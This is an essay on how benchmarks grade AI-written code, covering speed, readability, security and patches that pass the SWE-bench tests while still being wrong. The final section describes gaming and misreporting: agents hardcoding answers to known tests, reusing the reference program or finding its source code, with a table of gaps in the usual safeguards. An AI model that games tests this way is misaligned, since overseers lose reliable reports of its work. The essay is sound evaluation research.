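| 99.99% | 93% |

An improvement from 90% to 99% removes nine-tenths of the mistakes but leaves the score near zero. A further improvement of less than one percentage point raises it to nearly half.

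The verdict can't contain more information than the test results it is calculated from, as the commenter says, but the average share of tests passed also loses information, including some that the verdicts keep. Suppose one model passes every test on half of its 200 tasks and 80% of the tests on each of the others, while a second model passes 90% on every task. Both average 90%, but the first has produced 100 programs with no known faults and the second has produced none. Yang and colleagues chose full solves because they wanted to know how many programs a model can build completely, and the first model is clearly better at that.

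This is a good argument against replacing full solves with an average, but not against publishing the distribution as well. Reporting only full solves can mislead readers about progress, because a model may improve for a long time before its score changes. Yang guessed in the Snorkel AI interview, published in June 2026, that a model might fully solve 80% of ProgramBench in a year to a year and a half. If that happens, the jump from one solved task to 160 will look sudden, even if the share of tests passed has been rising steadily.

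The real rise should be less steep than the table suggests. Failed tests tend to share causes, so a single fix can turn dozens of them into passes. The 200 tasks also differ greatly in difficulty, and models are likely to finish small tools such as cmatrix long before they finish FFmpeg.

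## Why speed, memory, readability and security are left out

A candidate that passes every test can still be too slow to use, hard to maintain or easy to attack. Yang and colleagues concede that ProgramBench does not measure running speed, memory use or disk space, so a model could match a program's behaviour with code "orders of magnitude slower" than the original. A copy a thousand times slower would take about 17 minutes to do what the original does in a second.

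Speed, memory use, readability and security are called non-functional properties because they concern how a program does its work, not what it outputs. A grader may leave out a property because it doesn't matter to the question being studied. Disk space, for instance, hardly matters when testing whether an AI can work out an undocumented file format. But a grader may also leave out a property that matters a great deal because it is hard to measure. The published score looks the same either way, so readers can easily assume that speed is unimportant when it simply wasn't measured. Yang and colleagues list the omission as a limitation and suggest adding constraints on such properties in future work.

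### Freedom to choose a language

The best reason to leave speed out of ProgramBench is that agents may write their copy in any language. They used the original's main language in only half of the runs. Python was the most common choice (36% of all runs), followed by Rust (25%), Go (20%), C or C++ (13%) and shell scripts (6%). Python usually runs far more slowly than C when both do the same calculation step by step. If a copy had to match the original's speed, an agent rebuilding a C program would often have to rule out Python.

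This is a good reason not to fail slow copies, but the benchmark could still publish each copy's running time next to its grade without making the agent any less free.

Ignoring speed also limits how well the benchmark can test software design, which Yang and colleagues want to test along with implementation. An engineer choosing a language for a media converter would think about speed early on. When speed doesn't affect the score, the sensible choice is whichever language makes the tests easiest to pass, so the benchmark can't show whether a model would choose well when speed matters. Models may not be good at even this easier choice. Some scored higher when Yang and colleagues banned the original program's language, which led the researchers to suggest that models may not reliably know which language suits a task.

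### How the rebuilt programs are organised

Agents may also organise their code however they like. Yang and colleagues compared the original programs with the copies that passed at least 75% of their tests. These copies came from 88 of the 200 tasks.

| Median | Original | AI-written copy |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 3,068 | 1,173 |
| Code files | 15 | 3 |
| Levels of folders | 2 | 1 |

The copies also had fewer functions, and these were mostly longer. Yang and colleagues give figures for four models, whose copies had 10% to 29% as many functions as the originals, with the average function 8% to 62% longer. Gemini 3.1 Pro's copies had the largest increase in function length, with a median of 10 functions of about 42 lines each, compared with 63 functions of about 26 lines in the originals.

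Long functions in a few large files can be hard to change, because a programmer has to understand more code at once. But the comparison doesn't show that the copies are badly designed. Some are shorter because they lack features; a copy could fail up to a quarter of its tests and still be included. Python also tends to need fewer lines than C. And a program that one agent writes in an afternoon may not need the 15 files of an original built by many people over years. The median project in ProgramBench is nearly eight years old and has had 22 contributors, who needed to work on different parts without getting in each other's way.

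The reference program is a poor standard of good design because nobody checked that its code was well organised. Marking a candidate down for having fewer files would repeat the mistake of grading by text similarity. A grader could still judge the candidate's design on its own merits, for example by asking programmers to add the same feature to the reference and the candidate and comparing how long each took. This would be expensive, so the reason for leaving it out is practical rather than one of principle.

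### Whether hardware makes speed too hard to grade

A program's speed depends on the machine and varies between runs on the same machine, as other programs compete for the processor and memory. The usual remedy is to run two versions on the same machine and compare their speeds.

*GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested this remedy on 102 tasks in which an agent must make existing software faster. It compares the agent's version with one that the project's developers had sped up. The agents' speedups over the original code differed quite a lot across three machines, but the share of tasks on which they kept up with the developers' version did not change, provided that each task had enough computing power.

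Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, found further problems when they reran the developers' own improvements from GSO and two similar benchmarks, SWE-fficiency and SWE-Perf. They ran them three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine, which had the same amount of memory and number of virtual processors but different processor models.

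| Benchmark | Tasks | Developers' version faster in all 12 runs | Also met the benchmark's own standard in all 12 | Median change in running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 | −54% |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 | −56% |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 | −0.03% |

The standard in the fourth column is the rule each benchmark used to select its tasks. GSO's rule is strict because it normally requires a speed-up of at least 1.2 times on every selected test. Most of GSO's improvements still made the program faster on every machine, but many fell short of the required speed-up at least once. SWE-Perf's timings varied less than those of the other two benchmarks, but its typical improvement was so small that a slight fluctuation could hide it.

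Differences in hardware are a good reason not to grade speed differences of a few percent, but they hardly justify missing a copy that is a hundred times slower than the original, which would be obvious on any of these machines.

*PERFOPT-Bench* (2026), which tried seven agent set-ups on twelve optimisation tasks, concludes that raw speed-up is an unreliable measure. A large gain may come from a timing error or from a shortcut that works only for the timed inputs. A grader therefore has to time programs on varied inputs and also check their outputs.

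Memory is easier to measure in some respects, because a grader can record a program's peak use. But the choice of language affects memory use too. A Python program needs memory for the interpreter before it does any work, which could make a tiny tool look wasteful. Comparing the programs on large inputs reduces the problem, since the data then takes up much more memory than the interpreter.

### How a time limit brings speed back in

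Even a grader that ignores speed needs a time limit, so a program can still fail for being slow. How slow it has to be to fail depends on the inputs.

Mergesort and insertion sort, for example, give the same output at very different speeds. On n items in random order, insertion sort makes about n²/4 comparisons and mergesort about n × log₂ n. The times below assume a computer that makes 100 million comparisons per second and ignore all other work.

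| Items in the list | Insertion sort | Mergesort |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0025 seconds | 0.0001 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | about 42 minutes | 0.2 seconds |

With a limit of ten seconds, insertion sort passes on lists of up to about 63,000 items. The two programs would get the same grade on a suite of short lists, but insertion sort would fail on a single list of a million items. The person who wrote the suite may not have intended to test speed. Anyone who publishes such a benchmark should state the time limit and how long the reference takes, so that readers can tell how much slowness the tests allow.

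T2J-Bench's PyTorch-to-JAX tasks deliberately test speed with a time limit. Feng and colleagues argue that performance is part of correctness because training or serving a model is practical only within a computing budget, so a new version that gets every number right but runs too slowly has not replaced the old one. If a full training or serving run takes more than roughly twice as long as the original, the new version gets zero for the checks that depend on that run, just as it would if it crashed. Feng and colleagues say that an agent has to optimise its code properly to stay within the limit, for instance by compiling it for fixed-size arrays.

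Their argument is convincing for this kind of task, because teams often move code to another framework to use new hardware, and a version that wastes the hardware defeats the purpose. It is less convincing for a small command-line tool, where a user may not notice the difference between 10 and 50 milliseconds.

They apply the principle somewhat inconsistently. They rejected fixed numerical tolerances as arbitrary, yet a program that takes 1.9 times as long as the original loses nothing, while one that takes 2.1 times as long gets zero for the full-run checks. This is a reasonable compromise in practice, since a factor of two leaves plenty of room for random variation. The penalty is also milder than the principle suggests. Half of the reward comes from numerical checks outside the full runs, so a slow program that is otherwise perfect keeps at least half of its marks.

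### GSO's speed requirement

The purpose of a GSO task is to make code faster. A candidate has to pass the correctness checks and achieve at least 95% of the developers' speed-up. If the original code takes ten seconds and the developers' version takes two, the agent's version has to finish within about 2.1 seconds. A version that takes 2.5 seconds fails, although it is four times as fast as the original.

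Shetty and colleagues also varied the speed requirement. When they set it to zero, so that only correctness counted, the best model, Claude 4.0, succeeded on 70% of the tasks. When they set it to 95%, every model succeeded on fewer than 5%. Agents have since improved a lot. Chen and colleagues list a top score of 41% as of April 2026, for Claude Opus 4.6.

The starting code already gives the right outputs, so an agent that changed nothing should have scored close to 100% on correctness. A score of 70% means that the model broke the program in about 30% of its attempts. It doesn't measure whether any attempt made the program faster, so a grade based only on outputs is almost useless by itself for an optimisation task.

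GSO also shows that the reference need not be the best possible program. In one task, o4-mini rewrote the code that reads an image file to avoid decompressing every frame, and Shetty and colleagues judged this solution fundamentally better than the developers' own. Comparing a candidate's speed with the reference's is still useful because it shows whether users would lose speed by switching to the candidate.

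### Whether programmers agree on good code

The usual objection to grading readability is that programmers don't agree on what is readable. For example, some like many short functions, while others find them tiresome to follow. Studies of whether a project would accept AI-written code give some idea of how much programmers disagree.

METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a software project, to review 296 AI-written changes for three open-source projects. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, and the models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, without being told which changes were human-written and which were AI-written.

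The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes. This supports the objection, because all of these changes had once been good enough, but it doesn't show that the judgements were random. The maintainers thought that about 85% of the human changes were at least four-fifths of the way to being acceptable, so many of the rejections may have been over details. They also worked without their usual automatic checks, and a project's standards can change over the years.

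The maintainers were much harder on the AI-written changes than on the human ones. METR estimates that they would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests, even after adjusting for how often they rejected good human work. On the adjusted scale, where the human changes score 100%, the models' average score was 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests. This suggests that opinions about code are more than taste, which would probably have affected the human and AI-written changes about equally.

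Only part of this gap is about readability. The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection. Some said that the change didn't fix the problem or that it broke other code, which are failures of behaviour that the tests missed. Others objected to code quality, such as wordiness or ignoring the project's conventions. The models also had only one attempt, while a human developer can usually respond to a reviewer's comments. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and newer models may do better.

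METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and smaller study, gives a better idea of what was missing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the developers' tests 38% of the time on 18 tasks from two large projects. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its solutions and judged that none was ready to merge into the project. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting or similar faults. These four were still useful. The reviewers estimated that each would take 26 minutes to fix, while the original developers had needed 1.3 hours on average to do each of the 18 tasks from scratch.

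METR notes that both projects are large and have unusually high standards, which many other projects don't need. It also considers whether such standards will matter less once AI agents do most of the maintenance. A 1,000-line file may not be a problem for an agent that can read a whole program in seconds. METR thinks this is somewhat unlikely, because good documentation and tests help any large project to grow. Nobody knows yet, but the possibility makes it harder to treat today's conventions as a fixed standard for AI-written code.

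### FrontierCode's answer

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has built a benchmark based on whether a maintainer would merge a change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks written by more than 20 open-source maintainers, who each spent over 40 hours per task. The maintainers set the requirements, called blockers, that a change must meet before they would merge it. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Other solutions get a weighted score that also includes criteria such as style and readability.

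Much of the grading is automatic. One check runs the project's own build and formatting tools. Another runs the agent's new tests on the old, faulty code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there doesn't detect the fault. A third limits which files the agent may change and by how much. A language model judges only what is hard to check automatically, such as whether the code follows the project's usual patterns.

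A behavioural grader would miss a fault in how Claude Opus 4.8 handled one task, which was to create a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning in a program. For warnings several lines long, Claude consistently used the function for the first line and wrote the other lines straight to standard error. The user sees the same text either way, but if someone later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each will go there. The maintainer had made this a blocker, rightly, because the instructions asked for the function everywhere.

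Comparing outputs could not have caught this mistake, because it doesn't change the output. It causes damage only when somebody edits the program, which shows that running a program can't measure every property that matters.

In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* covers a later version of the benchmark, whose scores may not be comparable with these.

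Lu and colleagues admit that designing such a marking scheme is "inherently subjective". To test each scheme, its author tries to get a deliberately bad solution to pass and then a good but unusual one to fail. They report 81% fewer misjudged solutions than other leading benchmarks, but this is Cognition's own figure, and outsiders can't easily check it because the company doesn't plan to publish the tasks. The approach is also labour-intensive. At 40 hours per task, a benchmark the size of ProgramBench would take 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work for one person.

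### Security and inputs that nobody is supposed to send

Security is the hardest of these properties to justify leaving out, because an insecure program can expose its users' data without anybody noticing.

A grader that compares outputs is poorly suited to finding security faults, because it normally tests only inputs that the task allows, while an attacker can send anything. Suppose a website checks passwords by pasting the user's name into a database command. This works for every ordinary name, but someone who types database code instead of a name may be able to log in without a password. The program could be functionally equivalent to a secure reference and still have this fault.

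*BaxBench* (2025) tests function and security together. It asks models to write the backend of a web application, the part that runs on a server and handles requests from strangers. The benchmark runs functional tests on each program, then attacks it with exploits, which are inputs designed to break into it. The best model, OpenAI's o1, wrote correct programs 60% of the time. Across all models, exploits succeeded against more than half of the correct programs on average. If that rate held for o1, fewer than 30% of its programs would have been both correct and safe from these attacks.

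These results are for models from early 2025, so they are a poor guide to how secure AI-written code is now. They do show that passing functional tests was poor evidence of security. The true share of insecure programs may have been higher than measured, since a program that resists a fixed set of attacks could still be vulnerable to others.

The reference program isn't a reliable standard for security. Many widely used programs have had serious security faults, and a candidate that safely rejects a malicious file could fail because its output differs from that of a reference that mishandles the file. Running known attacks against the candidate avoids this problem because the attacks should fail regardless of what the reference does.

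### The trouble with a combined score

A grader who measures several properties might want to combine them into one number. Suppose one candidate takes half the reference's time but twice its memory, and another takes twice the time but half the memory. To score them, the grader has to decide how much memory a second is worth, and the answer is different for a phone and for a data centre.

Even combining results for speed alone involves such choices. Shetty and colleagues give the example of a program that becomes ten times slower on one test and 1,000 times faster on another. The geometric mean of these two speed-ups, 0.1 and 1,000, is 10, which suggests a tenfold improvement, but the harmonic mean is about 0.2, which suggests a fivefold slowdown. They chose the harmonic mean to penalize slowdowns heavily.

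SWE-fficiency applies a harmonic mean across whole tasks. For each task, it divides the agent's speed-up by the developers', and it treats any result below 0.001 as 0.001. An agent that matches the developers on 497 of the 498 tasks and gets the minimum on the other would score only 0.33 instead of 1:

498 / (497 + 1/0.001) ≈ 0.33

Chen and colleagues found this effect in real results. For eight agents on both the GSO and SWE-fficiency leaderboards, the ten worst tasks accounted for 58.5% to 82.8% of the weight in each agent's SWE-fficiency score. When they raised the minimum from 0.001 to 0.5, six of the eight agents changed rank. The agent based on GPT-5 came seventh of the eight on GSO and second on SWE-fficiency, though some of that difference is due to the benchmarks' different tasks.

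The complaint about arbitrary weights is therefore justified, but only when a grader combines the measurements. Publishing them separately avoids the problem.

### Correctness first, other properties alongside

A common compromise is to require a candidate to pass the tests before anything else counts, and then to report its other properties separately. A report might state that a candidate passes all 770 tests, takes three times as long as the reference on large inputs, uses 40% more memory and withstands twelve known attacks. Someone who needs a quick replacement for a rarely used tool can accept this candidate even if it is too slow for someone who needs a fast program.

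Correctness has to come first because the other measurements mean little without it. For example, a program that prints nothing is very fast, uses hardly any memory and is easy to read, but it doesn't do its task.

Some benchmarks require more than correctness for a pass. GSO also requires speed, and FrontierCode lets a maintainer fail a program for anything that would prevent a merge. That makes sense when the requirement is part of the job. But each added requirement makes a failure harder to interpret, because readers can't tell from the verdict whether the program was wrong, slow or untidy.

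The gate also has a practical weakness because very few candidates may pass it. None of the copies in ProgramBench's first results passed all their tests, so there would have been no running times to report. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of code structure by including copies that passed 75% of their tests, but a copy may be short or fast because it lacks features.

Comparing models' averages can also mislead, because the models pass the output comparison on different tasks. In Yang and colleagues' figures, the programs that Claude Sonnet 4.6 copied successfully had a median of 182 functions, compared with 63 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so Sonnet evidently succeeded on larger programs. If its copies ran more slowly, that might only be because they had more to do. A fair comparison would use only the tasks on which both models succeeded, or would divide each copy's running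 time by the original's.

### When behaviour is enough

Leaving out speed, memory, readability and security is sound when the question is whether an AI can work out what a program does and reproduce it. That ability is most of what ProgramBench sets out to measure, and a slow Python copy that gives the right outputs is good evidence of it. Leaving these properties out is also reasonable for code that somebody will run a few times on their own data and throw away.

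A score based only on outputs misleads anyone who wants to know whether the AI-written program could replace the reference program in everyday use. A company that replaced its database with one that gave the same outputs but ran a hundred times slower would soon switch back. In a program that handles requests from the internet, an untested security flaw could do more harm than several wrong outputs.

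Leaving these properties out is most serious when improving one of them is the whole purpose of the work. People refactor code to make it easier to read and optimise it to make it faster, but an agent can get a perfect behavioural grade by returning the old program unchanged. Similarly, a team might translate C code into Rust to get rid of memory faults. Rust lets programmers switch off some of its safety checks, and a translation that does this throughout could pass every test without being any safer.

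Leaving these properties out matters more in training, because a model rewarded only for passing tests gets no extra reward for code that is also fast, clear or secure. METR suspects that this is one reason models do better on tests than in review. If so, models will be slowest to learn the properties that graders leave out.

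## Wrong programs that pass

Some of the AI-written changes that METR's maintainers rejected were false passes, meaning they had passed the tests without fixing the problem. Several research teams have tried to find out how common false passes are by writing extra tests and running them on programs that had already passed.

An early example was EvalPlus, which Liu, Xia and colleagues released in 2023 to strengthen the tests in HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems. It generated new inputs with a language model, altered them to get more, discarded any that a problem did not allow, and used reference solutions to get the correct outputs (Wu, Feng and colleagues, *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, 2026). *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that EvalPlus increased the number of tests 80-fold, and *Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports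 that pass rates fell by 15% to 20%.

Those problems are single functions. On SWE-bench Verified, the AI's patch (its set of edits) goes into a large project, where a mistake can break code far from the edited lines.

### Comparing passing patches with the developers' own

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined 877 patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, all written by three AI coding agents.

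Wang and colleagues first noticed that the benchmark runs only the test files that each project's developers edited when they made their own fix. When the researchers ran all the test files, 68 of the 877 patches (7.8%) failed a test that the developers' patch passed. This is strong evidence of real faults, since the researchers had already excluded unstable tests and failures that concerned only formatting, such as trailing spaces. One of these patches changed how Django, a framework for building websites, encodes session data, and apparently left it in a form that the matching decoder could not read.

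They built a tool called PatchDiff to find differences that no developer had tested for. It records which functions lead to the code that either patch changed, and gives GPT-4o mini, a language model, that code and both patches. The model then writes tests meant to pass with one patch and fail with the other. PatchDiff runs each promising test 20 times on each version to remove flaky ones. It found a difference between the AI's patch and the developers' for 260 of the 877 (29.6%).

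Wang and colleagues then took 77 of the 260 and judged each one by hand, using the task description, the code and the test results. They found 22 wrong and four right, and could not decide about the other 51. If the same share of all 260 is wrong, and the 23 patches that only the developers' tests had caught are added, about 11% of the passing patches are wrong. By this estimate, the agents' scores were too high by an average of 6.4 percentage points. (The paper's abstract says 6.2.)

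### Breaking the developers' patch on purpose

PatchDiff needs an AI's patch to start from, but SWE-ABS and PROBE (Li and colleagues' tool) start from the developers' patch. They add bugs to it that the existing tests miss, then write tests that catch those bugs. This is the mutation analysis described earlier, except that a language model makes most of the changes.

In SWE-ABS, GPT-5 first writes new tests and extends them to run more of the lines that the developers' patch affects. It then writes faulty versions of that patch that still pass the original tests. One task was to make a file reader accept `NO`, which marks a missing value, in any mix of upper and lower case. A faulty version that accepted only `NO` and `no` passed because none of the original tests used `No`.

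A majority vote of three language-model judgements determines whether each altered version behaves differently. GPT-5 adds a test to catch any faulty version that passes the new tests, and loosens any test that a harmless version fails. On 100 altered versions that people also labelled, the automatic judgement matched the human labels 98% of the time.

Yu and colleagues ran the finished tests on 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents at the end of 2025. The tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%, including at least one patch on 251 of the 500 tasks. The same was true of 97 of 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, which is much harder for agents, so difficult tasks do not necessarily come with better tests.

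PROBE edits only the functions that the developers' patch changed. It tries 32 fixed kinds of edit, such as replacing `and` with `or`, and asks GPT-5 mini for ten subtler faulty versions per task. On 385 of the 500 tasks, at least one faulty version passed every original test. The fixed edits produced such versions on 50 tasks, and GPT-5 mini did on 380. The total of 385 may be slightly too high, because Li and colleagues cannot rule out that some versions were harmless.

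PROBE keeps a new test only if the developers' patch passes it and a faulty version fails it. The developers' patch must still pass after harmless rewriting, such as renaming variables, and a language model screens out tests that depend on how the patch is written. This left 1,014 tests for 211 tasks. In total, 329 of about 3,850 previously passing patches from ten leading agents (8.5%) failed these tests, and the agents' scores fell by 4.2 to 9.0 percentage points.

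Both teams count a patch as wrong if it fails a new test, so their results depend on whether the new tests are fair. Yu and colleagues inspected the tests for all 500 tasks and revised those for 53, because those tests required details specific to the developers' patch. They also read 100 rejected patches, but only to sort the mistakes by type. Li and colleagues checked whether the rejections were justified for 66 patches. In one place they report that all 66 were invalid, and in another that one was ambiguous. Either result is reassuring, although Li and colleagues were judging tests that their own tool had produced.

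### What happened to the rankings

With the SWE-ABS tests, all 30 agents changed position, and the leader dropped to fifth. These changes are less dramatic than they sound, because the agents' scores were so close that a few tasks could separate several places. UTBoost, an earlier tool that also generates extra tests, rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches, yet 24 of the 30 agents still changed position. The correlation between the original ranking and the SWE-ABS ranking was 0.82.

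The other two studies found smaller changes in ranking. The three agents in the PatchDiff study kept their order even when every patch that differed from the developers' was removed, although the gap between second and third shrank from 7.2 percentage points to 2.2. With PROBE's tests, the top four agents kept their order, but some of the others changed places.

SWE-ABS and PROBE also disagree with each other. These are the scores, in percent, of five agents that both teams retested:

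| Agent | Original tests | With SWE-ABS | With PROBE |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8 | 62.2 | 72.4 |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4 | 65.4 | 71.4 |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8 | 61.2 | 68.8 |
| EPAM AI | 76.8 | 63.8 | 69.4 |
| ACoder | 76.4 | 61.8 | 69.0 |

SWE-ABS and PROBE both strengthened the tests for the same benchmark, but SWE-ABS puts live-SWE-agent three points ahead of TRAE, while PROBE leaves it one point behind. A stricter test suite therefore does not reliably show which of two agents with close scores is better. The original scores are clearly too high, but it is much less clear that the new rankings are more accurate than the old one.

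### Two patches that passed

Django's `escape()` function converts characters with a special meaning in web pages into codes. The task django-11276 changed its output so that an apostrophe becomes `&#x27;` instead of `&#39;`. Another function, `urlize()`, turns web addresses into links. It may receive text that `escape()` has already processed, so it has to turn the codes back into characters before it builds the link.

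The developers updated both `escape()` and `urlize()`. The AI agent TRAE updated only `escape()`, so `urlize()` still looked for the old code, and addresses containing the new code could come out wrong. TRAE's patch passed because the developers' test checked only the output of `escape()`, which was correct.

PROBE found the gap by altering `urlize()` in the developers' patch, after which every test still passed. GPT-5 mini then wrote a test that runs both functions and checks the finished address, and TRAE's patch failed it. A reviewer who read only the lines TRAE changed could easily have missed the mistake too, because it is in a function the patch doesn't touch.

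The other case, Codec-10, comes from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java programs. A program was supposed to change `mb` to `m2` at the end of a text but did so at the start. It used the regular expression (a pattern for matching text) `^mb`, which matches `mb` at the start. The developers replaced it with `mb$`, which matches `mb` at the end.

Chandramohan, Jancic and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmark Data To Applicable Program Repair*, describe an AI-written patch for this bug that passes all the tests but fails on `mb123`, which starts with `mb` but does not end with it. Testing `mbmb`, which starts and ends with `mb`, would not expose the mistake because the patch handles that text in a different branch of the code.

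Chandramohan and colleagues' system produced passing patches for 75 of 257 bugs, but they do not report how many of those patches were wrong. Their examples therefore show how wrong patches can pass, but not how often this happens.

### Why the tests missed the mistakes

Most false passes in these studies have one of four causes:

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| The tests never run the faulty code | A patch for the mathematics library SymPy uses the name `SympifyError` without defining it. Python reports this only when that line runs. |
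| The tests run the code but don't check the part of the result that is wrong | Looping over a Django `Paginator` should produce `Page` objects. The test converts them to a list and checks only the contents, so raw data passes too. |
| The damage is elsewhere in the program | TRAE's patch changes `escape()` and leaves `urlize()` broken. |
| The tests lack the input that triggers the fault | A patch for the documentation tool Sphinx prints the Python expression `A[()]` as `A[]`, which is invalid. No test used empty brackets. |

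Li and colleagues examined why faulty programs had passed the tests on 77 of the affected tasks. The tests were missing inputs on 43 tasks, never ran some code paths on 15, and checked results too weakly on 13. On the other six, the tests started from too clean a state. For example, one test never ran a program with a database password already set.

Some of the missing inputs were common ones. In Cli-3, another bug from Defects4J, the program should produce one type of number for `4` and another for `4.5`. The relevant test used only `4.5`, so a patch that always produced the decimal type passed. On a task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the original inputs gave the same result whether the program rounded a number or cut off its decimals. The averaging tool's three-list suite has the same weakness.

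Damage elsewhere in the program seems to matter more for real AI-written patches than for deliberately broken ones. Of the 66 rejected patches that Li and colleagues read, 27 failed tests that followed data through several parts of a program, as in the `urlize()` case. In Wang and colleagues' sample, 11 of the 22 wrong patches fixed the reported problem but broke something else. PROBE can easily miss this kind of fault because the faulty versions it learns from alter only functions that the developers changed, and an AI may break other functions.

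Here too, line coverage was a weak guide to whether tests catch wrong programs. In SWE-ABS, GPT-5's first set of new tests caught wrong patches that had previously passed on 190 tasks. Extending the tests to lines that had not run raised this only to 198, while adding tests aimed at faulty versions raised it to 251.

### When a difference is not an error

A difference from the reference can be harmless if it affects only inputs the task does not allow or behavior the task does not specify. SWE-bench's task descriptions leave a lot unspecified because most began as ordinary bug reports.

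This is why Wang and colleagues could not decide whether 51 of their 77 patches were correct. One of these patches was for the plotting library Matplotlib, which crashed when a user tried to save a figure in a particular format because the figure's canvas, the object it is drawn on, could not be saved. The AI's patch leaves the canvas out and sets it to nothing when the figure is loaded again, while the developers' patch keeps it available. The task required only that saving work, so either patch could be acceptable.

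Wang and colleagues' estimate that about 11% of the passing patches are wrong assumes that all the undecided cases are right. If all of them were wrong, the share would be about 31%. The true share is probably somewhere in between. Li and colleagues mistake the share of patches that differ for the share that are wrong when they cite Wang and colleagues as finding that 29.6% of passing patches are incorrect.

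Tests based on the developers' patch can turn harmless differences into failures. One task was to stop the testing tool pytest from crashing when it displayed certain data. The developers' patch happened to shorten the displayed text to 42 characters, and SWE-ABS produced a test that required this limit, although the task didn't include one. Yu and colleagues found and corrected this test, but other cases are harder to judge. They count 25 patches as wrong because the patches fail if a database password is a number instead of text, but somebody could reasonably assume that a password is always text.

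The 53 tasks with revised tests make up 11% of the tasks but still account for 501 of the 2,184 rejections (23%). The original tests for those tasks may have been unusually weak, or the revision may have missed some unfair requirements. Without those 501 rejections, SWE-ABS would reject 15.2% of the passing patches instead of 19.8%.

Asking people to decide does not remove the problem, because they can disagree about whether a patch is correct. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment by Xuan-Bach Le's team in which 35 professional developers judged 189 patches, five to a patch. All five agreed on only 118 of them. Human verdicts can also be hard to check. Chandramohan and colleagues, for example, call a patch for another Java bug incorrect without giving an input on which it fails.

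### Judging patches against the task description

One way to avoid penalising harmless differences is to take the requirements from the task description and use the developers' patch only to check new tests. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with AI agents. One agent lists what the description requires, looks for requirements that a passing program may have missed, and writes tests for them. The developers' patch must pass each test. A second agent then rejects any test that checks for something the description does not require. This agent does not use the developers' code to work out what is required.

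Some requirements are implied but never stated. If most of the AI models that passed the original tests miss such a requirement, TestJack treats it as ambiguous and does not count it against them. For example, one task was to add a setting that shows whether a text display is following new entries as they arrive. The description did not say what value the setting should have when automatic scrolling is turned off. All 30 AI-written programs that TestJack checked followed the same reasonable reading, which differed from the developers'. This rule prevents unfair rejections, but it can excuse a mistake that most models share, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge.

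TestJack rejected 34.4% of 4,487 passing programs from five benchmarks. One benchmark, DeepSWE, accounted for 1,240 of the 1,545 rejections, and the rejection rate across the other four was 18.6%. The rate was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified and 29.2% on SWE-Bench Pro.

Some of the rejections are hard to dispute. One SWE-Bench Pro task was to make the music server Navidrome store the locations of each album's images in a new database column. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code that used the column but never created it. The only graded test for this task checked that the program could find a file called `cover.jpg`, so the patch passed. Some of the project's existing tests fail with this patch because the column is missing, but the benchmark doesn't run them.

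DeepSWE's developers wrote its tests from scratch to avoid the weaknesses of tests taken from old projects, yet TestJack rejected 43.5% of the programs that passed them. This may be partly because the tasks are long, and a task with many requirements gives an AI more chances to miss one that the tests don't check.

Yao and colleagues also ran SWE-ABS on three of their benchmarks, and TestJack's full check confirmed only about half of the 248 rejections SWE-ABS made. This is a good reason not to treat every SWE-ABS rejection as a wrong program. The other half weren't necessarily unfair, though, because TestJack searches for faults only a limited number of times and can miss them.

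### How common false passes are on SWE-bench Verified

| Method | Passing patches | Share counted as wrong | Basis for the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchDiff | 877 from three agents | About 11% (estimate) | People judged a sample of 77 |
| SWE-ABS | 11,041 from 30 agents | 19.8% | New tests, some of which people revised |
| PROBE | About 3,850 from ten agents | 8.5% | New tests, after automatic screening |
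| TestJack | 805 from one model | 7.6% | AI agents applied the task description |

Wu and colleagues warn against pooling or directly comparing rates like these, because each study checked different patches and used its own rule for judging a patch wrong. The methods designed most carefully to exclude harmless differences gave rates of roughly 8% to 11%. SWE-ABS's higher rate probably includes some unfair rejections, but it may also include real faults that the other methods missed.

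The lower figures could still be too low, since each method finds only some of the faults. When Li and colleagues ran UTBoost on the patches from their ten agents, it rejected 129 and PROBE rejected 329, but both tools rejected only 14 of the same patches. If every rejection was correct, at least 444 of the patches were wrong, or about 11.5%.

Subtracting only the false passes can leave an agent's score too low, even if every new rejection is fair. OpenAI's audit found that some of the original tests reject working solutions, and none of the four studies rechecked the patches that had failed those tests.

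## Programs written to satisfy the tests

A program can pass the averaging tool's three-list suite without calculating a mean, by recognising `1 2`, `4 4 4` and `10 20 40` and printing `1.50`, `4.00` and `23.33`. The grader compares only outputs, so it can't distinguish this program from one that calculates means. The wrong patches described above mostly passed by accident, but an agent can also deliberately write code just to pass the tests, especially if its score or training reward depends on them.

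| Shortcut | Usual safeguard | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Storing the answers to known tests | Held-out tests | No held-out test covers the feature with stored answers |
| Reusing the reference program | Grading where the reference is absent | Another installed program does the same job |
| Looking up the reference's source code | No internet access | Copies of the code remain on the agent's machine |
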